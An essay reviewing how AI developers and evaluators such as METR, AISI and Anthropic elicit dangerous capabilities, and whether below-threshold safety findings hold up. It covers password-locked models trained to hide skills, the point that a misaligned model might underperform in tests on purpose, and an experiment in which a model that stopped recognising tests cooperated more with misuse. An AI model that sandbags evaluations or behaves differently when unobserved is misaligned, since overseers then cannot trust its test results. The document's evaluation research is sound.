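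Calling a failure spurious implies that it would be easy to fix, and METR ran a small test of this. It took ten failed runs in which GPT-4o suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. Staff rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until they got one without the fault, and let the model continue, repeating the correction whenever the fault came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Half of the others failed because the model got stuck repeating itself, so fixing one fault had exposed another. GPT-4 Turbo, a weaker model, recognized the unsupported jump in all 20 examples METR tried, which suggests that a scaffold could make this correction automatically.

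Four successes in ten runs is weak evidence about the true rate, which could be anywhere from about 12% to 74% at 95% confidence. METR had also chosen the runs from tasks where it expected spurious failures, and some may have succeeded because they got a second try, regardless of the fault. If 40% of all the spurious failures could be rescued, about a fifth of GPT-4o's failed runs would become successes. That would be a useful improvement, but much smaller than the 51% of failures labeled spurious.

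METR found that the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. Their reasoning and planning looked strong, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. When scores are still rising at the end of testing, the final score mostly reflects how much time the testers had.

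METR judged that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious. One of its researchers later cautioned that the definition of "spurious" was broad, and estimated from experiments with earlier models that a small amount of effort would fix about half of such failures. If that estimate is right, a small amount of effort would have removed the cause of roughly a third of o1's failures. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, so these figures do not describe the released model.

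METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) shows how much a result can depend on matching the scaffold to the model. METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but could not bring out the capabilities of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The model seemed to have had little training as an agent, and it sometimes repeated the same failing action very many times. METR switched to a more elaborate scaffold that proposed six actions at each step, scored each one twice, and took the action with the best average score. METR called the resulting improvement significant.

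With the new scaffold, DeepSeek-V3 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take human experts about half an hour. That put it level with the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below o1 and the upgraded Sonnet. METR used different scaffolds for some of these models, choosing what worked best for each. This made the ranking fairer than a single scaffold would have, but a model's position also depended partly on how much work METR put into that model. METR spent less time on DeepSeek-V3 than on the others.

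On AI research tasks, DeepSeek-V3 did better in early runs with an older scaffold called AIDE than with the scaffold that had greatly improved its results on other tasks. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, made no significant difference. METR speculated that basic agent training could significantly improve DeepSeek-V3's abilities as an agent, but also that more elicitation would not significantly change the overall results. Both could be true if the model improved a lot but still fell short of the best existing models.

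### Capabilities hidden on purpose

In all of these experiments, nobody knew the model's true ability, so nobody could tell how close the testers had come to it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to perform a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They used the score with the password as the upper limit, then tried to reach it without the password and measured how close they came.

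The study distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it, which testers easily confuse. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the skill itself, for example by including a dictionary in a translation test. A capability is hidden when a reasonable prompt would elicit it but the tester does not know that prompt.

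On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance by fine-tuning on a single good example. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. The models performed weakly on ordinary prompts, as designed, so the study shows that fine-tuning can succeed where an ordinary prompt fails. It does not compare fine-tuning with skilled prompting, since the models had no special resistance to jailbreaks.

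The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often well short of its own full ability, and adding more examples did not fix this. Greenblatt and colleagues applied this finding to Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 Opus for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which had used examples from an earlier Claude to fine-tune the model. Anthropic had done the kind of fine-tuning that critics often ask for, but Greenblatt and colleagues argued that less can be concluded from the tests because the earlier Claude may have been too weak to supply good examples.

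Testers who have no good examples but can recognize a good answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successes. In the study, this recovered most of the hidden ability at writing and criticizing code, provided that the model already succeeded occasionally. It worked less well in math, where the imitated model was so poor that there was little success to reward. Testers would also lack good examples for a model whose hidden ability exceeded that of any human expert, because no person could write them.

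Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these were. The researchers had recently trained the models to do the tasks well, which probably made the skills easier to recover. In a toy version of the experiment, models trained from the start to hide the skill needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The study also covers only what a prompt could in principle bring out, so it doesn't estimate what tools, scaffolding or a large training run might add.

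### Telling a real gain from a lucky one

Testers can exaggerate the gain from better elicitation as well as miss it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and a tester tries 20 prompts that are all equally good. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 39% on average. If the tester reports this as a nine-point gain, the gain will disappear on new tasks because no prompt is better than the others.

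The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute in 2024) wrote a checklist, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, to prevent such mistakes. It begins with a suitable baseline, because a careless one makes any gain look large. Researchers also choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study, where they can find broken tools with little effort.

The protocol then calls for two standard precautions from machine learning. Researchers must prevent data leakage, where information about the test gets into the material they use to improve the model or its prompts. They must also allow for differences between practice tasks and test tasks, since a prompt tuned on short puzzles may not help with long ones. AISI has its teams report failed methods as well as successful ones, which saves colleagues from repeating the failures and keeps lucky successes from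 looking like a pattern.

The checklist still calls for thorough elicitation, including finding and fixing glaring failures, giving the model appropriate tools, and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats some of this as a craft whose norms are still developing, so two teams that followed the checklist could get different scores.

METR's GPT-4 study used a similar safeguard. According to METR's *Resources*, the study measured its improvements on new tasks to avoid overfitting to the ones that had guided work on the scaffold. METR could not do this for DeepSeek-V3's AI research tests because it had no separate practice tasks for them and had found that its general practice tasks were a poor guide to AI research. It therefore did less elicitation on those tests. This avoided inflating the scores through overfitting but may have left them further below what the model can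 do, a trade-off that any team with few tasks faces.

AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved results about as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold safety buffer, near the bottom of that range.

### Token budgets

A model can also fail because it reaches its token limit. In early 2024 this seemed a minor concern. METR gave its GPT-4 agents 500,000 tokens per task and found that their scores had leveled off by then. It also found that GPT-4o improved less than people did when given a larger budget. For models like these, a generous cap probably had little effect on scores.

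The cap matters more for models that make good use of extra tokens. A reasoning model also uses part of its budget for thinking, so a limit that suited GPT-4 may leave it too little for the task. In 2026, AISI pointed out that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Those tasks are often the most relevant to severe harm. The Last Ones, a simulated network that AISI uses for hacking tests, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. No model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

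AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on experiments with the security firm Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. The Decoder gives figures from AISI's work across several fields. About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. Success rates rose about 25% on two sets of software engineering tasks when the budget went from one million tokens to ten million, and about 22% on a difficult academic exam with budgets of up to five million. The newest models were still improving on the cybersecurity tasks above 100 million tokens, and testers had not found where the scores level off.

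A tight token budget doesn't always hide much capability, however. When AISI capped a set of narrower hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still solved nearly all of the longest ones, which would take a person up to 12 hours. More tokens could hardly have raised those scores, so the lack of harder tasks was a bigger problem than the cap. A test that a model nearly aces can't reveal an elicitation gap, even if the gap would be large on harder tasks.

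Testers can also split a model's time into many short attempts instead of one long one. On AI research tasks, METR gave DeepSeek-V3 repeated half-hour runs and kept the best result. With 32 runs, or 16 hours in total, the model did about as well as o1 did with one hour. METR left out one task because a model could do well on it by guessing numbers, and repeated attempts would have made a lucky guess more likely.

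### Why a gap measured on one model may not fit another

The largest gains in these experiments came from removing whatever kept the model from using abilities it already had. GPT-4 Turbo could reason about code, but Meta's format prevented it from doing so. Gemini 1.5 Flash needed a clear instruction, and the password-locked models needed an example. Raw GPT-4 is a partial exception, since OpenAI's post-training may have taught it new skills as well as drawing out existing ones. Refining a set-up that already worked added much less, as with METR's reward model and DeepSeek-V3's temperature setting. The likely gain therefore depends heavily on how good the first test was, which readers can't judge from the score alone.

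The effect of better elicitation also depends on the task, even when the model improves by the same amount. Suppose a better scaffold raises the chance of completing each step of a task from 90% to 95%. The chance of success then rises from 81% to 90% on a two-step task, and from 12% to 36% on a 20-step task. The gain on the longer task is more than twice as large in percentage points, and the chance of success triples. If a much weaker model had a 50% chance at each step, the same five-point improvement would leave it failing the 20-step task essentially every time. A tester would see no gap and might wrongly conclude that the scaffold was useless.

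For the same reason, evaluators can't correct other models' scores by adding the roughly 30% that Gemini 1.5 Pro gained from a few weeks of work. Adding 30% to a score of zero still gives zero, although a better scaffold might let that model score above zero.

The gains from elicitation also change as developers change how they train models. Developers now train many models to reason at length and use tools, so testers gain less from asking for step-by-step reasoning and more from allowing a bigger budget. In March 2024, METR found that considerable effort on GPT-4's scaffold produced no statistically significant gain. Six months later, a few days of similar work on o1-preview raised its scores substantially.

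## Can a below-threshold finding be trusted if the elicitation was weak or unknown?

A below-threshold finding can be true even when the testing behind it was poor. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, accepted that the model in Meta's hacking tests wasn't dangerous, but wrote that Meta was "totally wrong" to think its tests had ruled the danger out. The same reasoning could have led Meta to miss a real danger in a later model.

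### What the finding assumes

Suppose a model scores 20 on a hacking test, and its developer would treat a score of 50 as dangerous. The developer wants to conclude that nobody who matters could get the model to 50. For that to be true, the following must hold:

observed score + elicitation gap < threshold

If the published score is 20, the below-threshold conclusion is correct when the gap is 10 points, which puts the model's real level at 30, but false when the gap is 40 points, which puts it at 60. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which is the case, so the conclusion doesn't follow until somebody puts an upper limit on the gap. In 2024 readers often didn't have the threshold either.

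Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this criticism of safety testing in general. In *Declare and Justify* (November 2024), they argued that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Their follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, names capability elicitation as one of the strong assumptions testers have to make, and concludes that a model's failure to show a capability in a test isn't, on its own, strong evidence that it lacks that capability.

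Proposals for safety cases state the same assumption explicitly. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the premises of an inability argument, which holds that a model is too weak to be dangerous even with every restriction removed. The model must fail the test tasks even after being fine-tuned on them, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out the skill. The model must also stay incapable as people modify it after release, and the testers must be about as good as its users at thinking of ways to cause harm.

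The premise about fine-tuning has some experimental support. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers built models with hidden abilities and tested ways to recover those abilities. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task. A developer that relied on prompting alone would therefore have a weaker case that its model is below the threshold on tasks such as hacking.

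*Safety case template for frontier AI* includes a separate claim that testers did not under-elicit the model, and notes that developers' confidence in such claims will vary. When a case depends on several claims, all of them must be true, so even excellent threat modeling can't make up for an elicitation claim that nobody has defended. If a case depends on four independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

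Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations "cannot" establish upper bounds, which is right if establishing a bound means proving it, because no test can exclude a technique that nobody has invented yet. But a release decision doesn't need proof. A participant in the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* distinguished strict guarantees about future elicitation from probabilistic forecasts, and a developer could reasonably release a model based on a good forecast. When a test doesn't find a dangerous capability, it lowers the probability that the model has it, by an amount that depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if it was there.

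### Weak tests and undisclosed tests

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability before testing. If the capability is there, a strong test would find it 90% of the time and a weak test 30% of the time, and neither test gives false alarms. Finding nothing would lower the chance of danger to about 1% with the strong test, but only to about 7% with the weak one. A reader who doesn't know which test the developer ran, and thinks both equally likely, should estimate about 4%.

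When the testing is weak but the developer describes it, readers know to use the 7%. They may still accept the finding on other grounds, such as a very low score on an important task. For this reason, it was useful that Meta admitted it had not tried step-by-step prompting in its attack tests, and that Anthropic said it had probably under-elicited Claude 3 Opus.

When the testing is strong but undisclosed, the developer has good reason to believe the 1% figure, and its decision to release the model may be sound. Readers can't assess the evidence, so they can only take the developer's word for it. The custom training that OpenAI mentioned for GPT-4o could have been this strong, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

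Weak, undisclosed testing looks the same from outside. In that case, readers who settle on 4% are too optimistic, and the developer may be too if it hasn't noticed the weakness. For example, some of Anthropic's evaluations were missing techniques, and the company didn't disclose this until its October 2024 self-review.

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote that companies were under-eliciting their models and sharing too little for outsiders to tell how badly. One of his examples came from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for that model was ten times the gap Anthropic reported between the two models.

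Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability is another example. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

These examples show that large gaps occur, but not how common they are. Stein-Perlman called them cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic had also warned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that weaker elicitation explained the difference, but acknowledged that Anthropic might have had a good reason for its set-up.

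His main objection was that the companies seldom explained why their scores, even taken at face value, indicated safety, or what result would have changed their minds. Better elicitation wouldn't fix that, because a developer with a perfect measurement would still have to show what it implies about the danger.

### A worked example: Anthropic's autonomy line

Anthropic's yellow line for autonomy shows when an elicitation gap matters. To reach the line, a model had to pass three of five tasks, where a pass meant succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic required only one success because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved.

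The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any Claude model. They assume five equally hard tasks and independent attempts, so the average number of tasks passed is five times the chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average tasks passed, out of 5 | Chance of reaching the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.24 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.0 | 32% |
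| 10% | 3.3 | 77% |

A model has an even chance of reaching the line when its success rate is about 6.7%. A model at 5% would need to improve by about a third to get there, and a model at 0.5% would need to improve about thirteenfold. If a better scaffold doubled the success rate, the first model would probably reach the line, while the second would stay far below it.

In March 2024, Anthropic reported that Opus failed at least three of the five tasks, which is weak evidence for distinguishing these possibilities. Under the same assumptions, a model with a 0.5% success rate would get that result almost every time, but a model with a 5% rate would still get it 68% of the time. Counts of successful attempts would be much stronger evidence. Failing all 50 attempts, for example, would favor the 0.5% rate over the 5% rate by about ten to one.

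Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a model may also pass two of five tasks because it nearly always completes those two and has no chance at the other three. Doubling its success rates would not help it pass any more. To judge how close the model was to the threshold, a reader would need the result for each task.

More trials reduce uncertainty only about how the model performs in the set-up that the developer tested. Suppose a model failed 100 trials, its true success rate was 3%, the highest that this result allows, and a better scaffold doubled that rate. The model would then pass about 2.3 of Anthropic's five tasks on average, which is uncomfortably close to three. Another thousand trials with the old scaffold could rule out the 3% rate, but would not show how well the model would do with the new one.

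### When distance is enough

Anthropic defended its 2024 findings by saying that its models were too far below the thresholds for weak elicitation to matter. The 0.5% row shows that this can be a good defense. If a model would fall short even with a tenfold improvement in its score, readers don't need to know whether better elicitation would double or triple that score. But they do need the score and the threshold on the same scale, and some reason to think better elicitation wouldn't raise the score enough to reach the threshold.

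In his 2024 checklist, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Stein-Perlman agreed that full testing can waste money when a model is far from danger. He added that a hard test may not detect small differences between models that score close to zero. This also weakens the argument from distance, because one model might score zero for lacking every skill a task requires and another for lacking only one, and the test would put both at the same distance from the threshold.

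Barnett and Thiergart describe a harder version of the problem, in which a model might look safe because it narrowly fails tests of all five skills that an attack requires. But models can learn some skills from material in the prompt, without further training, so someone who supplied the right instructions could get the model to succeed at all five.

By 2025, distance from the threshold was a much less convincing reason to trust a below-threshold finding for some models. OpenAI released o3 as below its high threshold for biology while describing its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests. According to Stein-Perlman, o3 did well on one that OpenAI considered nearly saturated, and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why those results left o3 below the threshold. Because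 o3 appeared so close to it, even a small shortfall in elicitation could have affected the finding.

The hacking results varied more. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that carries out long research tasks, solved 70% of the professional-level challenges without internet access. OpenAI had said that its models could not sufficiently succeed at such challenges, but not what success rate would be sufficient. Stein-Perlman thought Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were low enough to suggest safety, although Google DeepMind had not published its thresholds. A low score can therefore be persuasive without a stated threshold, but only if any sensible threshold would be well above it.

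### What a safety buffer can cover

A developer can also rely on its safety buffer to cover the elicitation gap. In its first policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute and required new tests after every fourfold increase.

But the buffer was also meant to let training continue safely between tests. If a model fell just short of triggering the alarm and Anthropic then increased its effective compute almost fourfold before the next round, the sixfold buffer would have a factor of only about 1.5 left for elicitation. That is far less than the fivefold to twentyfold gains in the research that AISI cited.

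A developer can avoid this overlap by testing the final model thoroughly just before release, which leaves the whole buffer for elicitation. Anthropic did not have to apply its full protocol to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and readers could not tell how much of the buffer was left.

Whether a buffer can make up for weak elicitation depends on the kind of weakness as well as the buffer's size. Stein-Perlman thought weak elicitation acceptable if the buffer was large enough, but argued that developers basically had to use fine-tuning, chain of thought and simple tools because the possible gains from those were so large. A buffer is a reasonable way to allow for the gains from slightly improving a good scaffold, but a poor way to allow for the gains from letting a model run its code. He also warned that even the difference between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to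 predict.

Barnett and Thiergart also question whether models will acquire a measurable, milder capability well before the dangerous one, which a buffer needs in order to work. They suggest that a new elicitation method could raise both at once, so that a model would go straight from failing the test for the milder capability to having the dangerous one, and no margin would help much. Anthropic's 2023 policy acknowledged part of this risk when it said that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer to keep up with new elicitation techniques.

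A buffer can reassure people outside the company only if the developer says how large it is, what it has to cover besides gains from elicitation, and what evidence connects its size to those gains. After Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, readers didn't know the size of either the buffer or the elicitation gap it was meant to cover.

### When the test is easier than the real task

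A developer can also rely on a test that is easier than the real task. Anthropic, for example, simplified its copycat task by leaving out the misspelled web address. An Anthropic employee said this made sense because there are only so many good misspellings of the company's own address.

Stein-Perlman's checklist accepts using a strictly easier test in place of the full one, since a model will pass it before it can do the full task. It is more cautious about a different test that only seems easier. The relationship between scores on the two tests is uncertain, so the developer has to treat a lower score on the substitute as a warning. A developer whose model may be close to dangerous should also have the full test ready, or be prepared to pause until it does.

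The argument needs a reason to think that an attacker couldn't succeed without the skill being tested. In 2025 Anthropic offered one for its challenges in exploiting flawed programs. It argued that real systems run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated attempts to break in, so a model that can't regularly solve the challenges is unlikely to be much use to an expert. Readers can assess that argument for themselves. Barnett and Thiergart would worry that a real attack allows approaches the testers never included.

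But an easy test doesn't make up for bad elicitation, because a broken tool or a ban on reasoning affects easy tasks too. Meta's puzzle programs were far simpler than the software that security researchers work on, yet GPT-4 Turbo failed nearly all of them until Google gave it tools and room to reason. Anyone who inferred from those failures that the model would also fail at harder puzzles would have wrongly assumed that it couldn't solve the simple ones.

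Developers can also argue that tests exaggerate the danger. Most test tasks are short and self-contained, while a real attack might require a model to keep track of its work over weeks. A model that matches experts on a biology quiz may be much less useful in a laboratory, so a high threshold may be appropriate, and a modest elicitation gap may matter less. This is fair for some tests, but readers need to see the developer make the argument for the test in question. Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's biology thresholds absurd. He also noticed that Anthropic had described one biology benchmark as too saturated to rule out danger in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but omitted that warning when reporting on the Claude 4 models.

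### Attackers have limits too

Developers worried about misuse only need to find what attackers could get a model to do, and attackers, like evaluators, have limited time, money and skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept this as the best case for testing. If evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses of a model and still find none, they can reasonably conclude that it adds little risk of misuse.

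Evaluators can use versions of a model without safety training and fine-tune them for dangerous tasks, which customers of a guarded service can't do. These advantages last only while the developer keeps the model's weights secure, and Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who thought in 2024 that a determined government could steal the weights. Barnett and Thiergart also considered it extremely likely that evaluations at the time overlooked important threats or under-elicited models.

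*Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests that limited elicitation may be enough when the concern is unsophisticated attackers. For the most capable attackers, it calls for repeated rounds of prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little improvement. Even that may not match what a government could get from a stolen model by training it on a secret collection of software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart think that such an attacker might not bother with a model less skilled than its own staff, unless the model let it automate attacks on a scale it couldn't otherwise reach.

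The number of attackers matters as much as their individual skill. If 1,000 people work independently and each has a 0.5% chance of finding a trick that the testers missed, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99%, and that person may tell the others. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes that developers test with stand-ins who are at least as dangerous as the real attackers. It adds that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the whole machine learning research community. A company that publishes a model's weights, as Meta did, faces that problem.

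This reply can justify a developer's testing without a rare dataset or a year of scaffolding work, but not without step-by-step reasoning, which any user in 2024 could request in a few words. It works only if the report identifies the assumed attacker and shows that the testers had at least the same access and techniques. It doesn't apply to a misaligned model, which might underperform in tests on purpose.

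### Fixing a mistake after release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can respond when someone discovers a capability that the tests missed. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a released model turned out to be under-elicited and could pass the dangerous-capability tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to continue serving existing customers. Anthropic expected that the safety buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary.

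The procedure applied only once it was clear that the model could pass the tests. Anthropic learned in 2024 that the tests had lacked a basic technique, but that alone wouldn't have been enough for the procedure to apply. Someone would have had to rerun the tests with the technique added, and the model would have had to pass.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* says developers should monitor how people use a model, commit to revising the safety case when they learn something new, and have an emergency plan for taking the model offline. It says this can fail because harm may come faster than monitoring can detect it, or because companies have strong commercial reasons to avoid a shutdown. A developer also can't recall model weights that have been stolen or published.

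Redwood Research suggests forecasting improvements in elicitation and monitoring them as they happen. A developer could keep a fixed test version of its deployed system, chosen to be at least as risky as the real one, and apply each new elicitation technique to it. This would help most if the developer found the technique before attackers did. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests in October 2024, which gave attackers more time to find new techniques first.

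Being able to correct problems after release is a reason to release a model despite uncertainty about what it can do, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks a capability. A developer that relies on later correction should therefore be less confident in the below-threshold finding and tell readers how often it will retest, what result would make it act, and whether it can still withdraw the model.

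### From missing capabilities to safeguards

In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments but, once models became capable enough, would have to argue instead that nobody could use the dangerous capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. In biology, this shift happened within a year. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out dangerous biological capabilities. Within about three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have such capabilities.

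For those models, the argument about elicitation mattered much less. If a developer already assumes that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, there is no finding of harmlessness for a better scaffold to overturn. When a developer can't show that a model is below the threshold, protecting it as though it were above is a sensible way to deal with an unknown elicitation gap.

Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on the same day as Opus 4, so it still needed to show that Sonnet was below the biological threshold. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic kept saying Sonnet was weaker than Opus, which didn't show that Sonnet lacked the dangerous capability. Developers face the same problem at every higher threshold. A developer that concedes a model might help a small group of extremists may still claim that it wouldn't help a government. That claim requires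 stronger elicitation, because a government would be better at eliciting the model's capabilities.

Weak effort can also undermine tests of safeguards. If a developer reports that experts could not get past its filters, the result depends on how skilled they were and how long they tried. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 testing to take world-class experts on the threat at least many dozens of hours per topic. Readers can compare a developer's testing with that rough minimum, but no standard that specific applied to eliciting capabilities in the 2024 cards. Since filters don't stop someone who has stolen the weights from misusing the model, the developer also needs to justify its security claims.

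It is still important to know what a model can do without safeguards, because an attacker who defeats them gains access to those capabilities. A filter that stops 99% of attempts may be adequate if the remaining 1% yields information from a textbook, but badly inadequate if it yields a working design. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends testing separately for what the model can do without safeguards, but acknowledges that when elicitation is uncertain, the result only approximates the worst case.

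Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers' tests may also overstate how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary, quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment in which it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results changed little. Anthropic took this as some evidence that Opus 4.6 might assist misuse more often in real use than in tests. It also suggested a more benign explanation, that the model may recognize misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same in real use.

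Developers still rely on the argument that their models can't automate AI research, though the evidence for it has become thinner. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this capability, but wrote that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It had promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its strongest new models to avoid relying on those judgments alone.

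METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 members of its own staff. A survey avoids some of the usual elicitation problems, since employees can try the model on real projects with the tools they prefer. But it measures what those employees have managed to do with the model so far, they have a stake in the answer, and the sample is small. If 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed that the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job, up to about 17% of their colleagues might still disagree, at 95% confidence, and those colleagues could be the ones who had learned to get the most out of the model.

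## What should a report say about elicitation, and how do the 2024 cards compare?

Many of the doubts about the 2024 findings came from missing information, so several groups recommended what developers should publish. METR and Zach Stein-Perlman did so in 2024, early enough to influence some of the cards. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and STREAM, a reporting standard, followed in 2025.

### METR's procedure

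In its March 2024 guidelines, METR describes how to elicit a model's capabilities, from the first practice run to a final report. Testers begin with practice tasks, which they keep separate from the final test. They give the model basic fine-tuning and good tools, run it, read the failures, try to fix them, and run it again. They can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep emerging, the five most important causes.

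A developer that followed this rule could tell readers why it stopped, which OpenAI did not do in the GPT-4o card.

METR uses the term "tradeoffs" for failures that are neither clearly spurious nor clearly real. For example, an agent that checks every step for mistakes may use up its tokens before it finishes. Making it hurry would help on that task but could cause errors on others. Testers can either correct such failures during the final test, as they would a broken tool, or try to fix them using the practice tasks and count any that remain as real.

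METR designed the procedure so that an outsider could check it by reading transcripts, without running the model. Each failed run in the final test needs a summary of what happened, and the reviewer checks that the testers had an acceptable reason to leave the failure uncorrected. Leaving a real failure uncorrected is acceptable if the testers tried to fix it during practice and couldn't, or if it never appeared during practice.

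The guidelines also list warning signs. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task may be guessing, or the task may be faulty. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If discarding or repeating faulty runs significantly lowers the total score, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the test, because fixing those runs should only raise the score.

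At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking the first declaration later by asking another team to try to beat the score. That declaration is more useful than a general assurance of thoroughness because another team could disprove it. By their own accounts, Anthropic could not have made such a declaration about Claude 3 Opus, and METR could not have made one about o1-preview.

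METR had not yet run a complete evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, so they were more a proposal than an established method.

### Keeping the scaffold secret

A developer may not want to publish a scaffold that gives it an advantage over competitors. In his September 2024 checklist, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Stein-Perlman suggested two ways to show that a secret scaffold works. The developer can run the same model in the strongest relevant public scaffold and compare the scores, or it can use its own scaffold on a general test such as SWE-bench, where scores from other people's scaffolds provide a baseline.

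If a model scores 40% on a coding test with the developer's scaffold and 38% with the best public one, readers can tell that the private scaffold is at least competent, even if they know nothing about how it works. OpenAI provided part of such a comparison for o1 by reporting coding results in Agentless, which *model evals for dangerous capabilities* identifies as the best public scaffold for SWE-bench Verified at the time. Those results gave readers a reference point for coding, but didn't show how good OpenAI's scaffolds were for hacking or autonomous replication.

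Matching a public scaffold can also be a low bar, as METR's poor results with two popular open-source agents suggest. The comparison works best in fields where many people have competed to build good public scaffolds. In 2024, this was much more true of coding than of biology.

Stein-Perlman also wanted developers to read transcripts, fix the spurious failures or at least count them, and ideally publish a random sample of the transcripts. He recommended giving outside evaluators a helpful-only version of the model before release and letting them publish what they found. He listed fine-tuning the model on tasks similar to the test as only a bonus. One reader objected that this should be a core requirement, since machine learning researchers have long used fine-tuning to find the limit of what a model can do on a task.

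### Results from before and after safety training

FAR.AI's researchers argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) that developers should publish test results from both before and after safeguards are added. Post-mitigation tests are useful even when a model is too weak to be dangerous, because they show how well its safeguards work, and the developer may rely on similar safeguards for a stronger model.

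Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, illustrate this with four models. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. The team then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with chemical weapons. GPT-4o complied with about half of these and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judged only by their knowledge, the two models seem equally risky. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, so it resembles o1 if only refusals are measured, but it answered only about 45% of the chemistry questions correctly.

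The experiment doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to rate GPT-4o low for biological and chemical threats. Answering multiple-choice chemistry questions is very different from making a weapon, and Bowen and colleagues chose their cut-offs for dangerous knowledge and compliance arbitrarily, to demonstrate the method. They also lacked access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough that the public models would answer them. This is a reasonable workaround for testing knowledge, but it wouldn't work for a long task that a model refuses to start.

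FAR.AI found the developers' terms hard to compare. Anthropic did not specify how rarely its "low-refusal" models refused, and Meta's models "without guardrails" still refused some requests. The researchers proposed that a pre-mitigation model should comply with every request it can fulfill. Neither company had clearly tested a model that met this definition.

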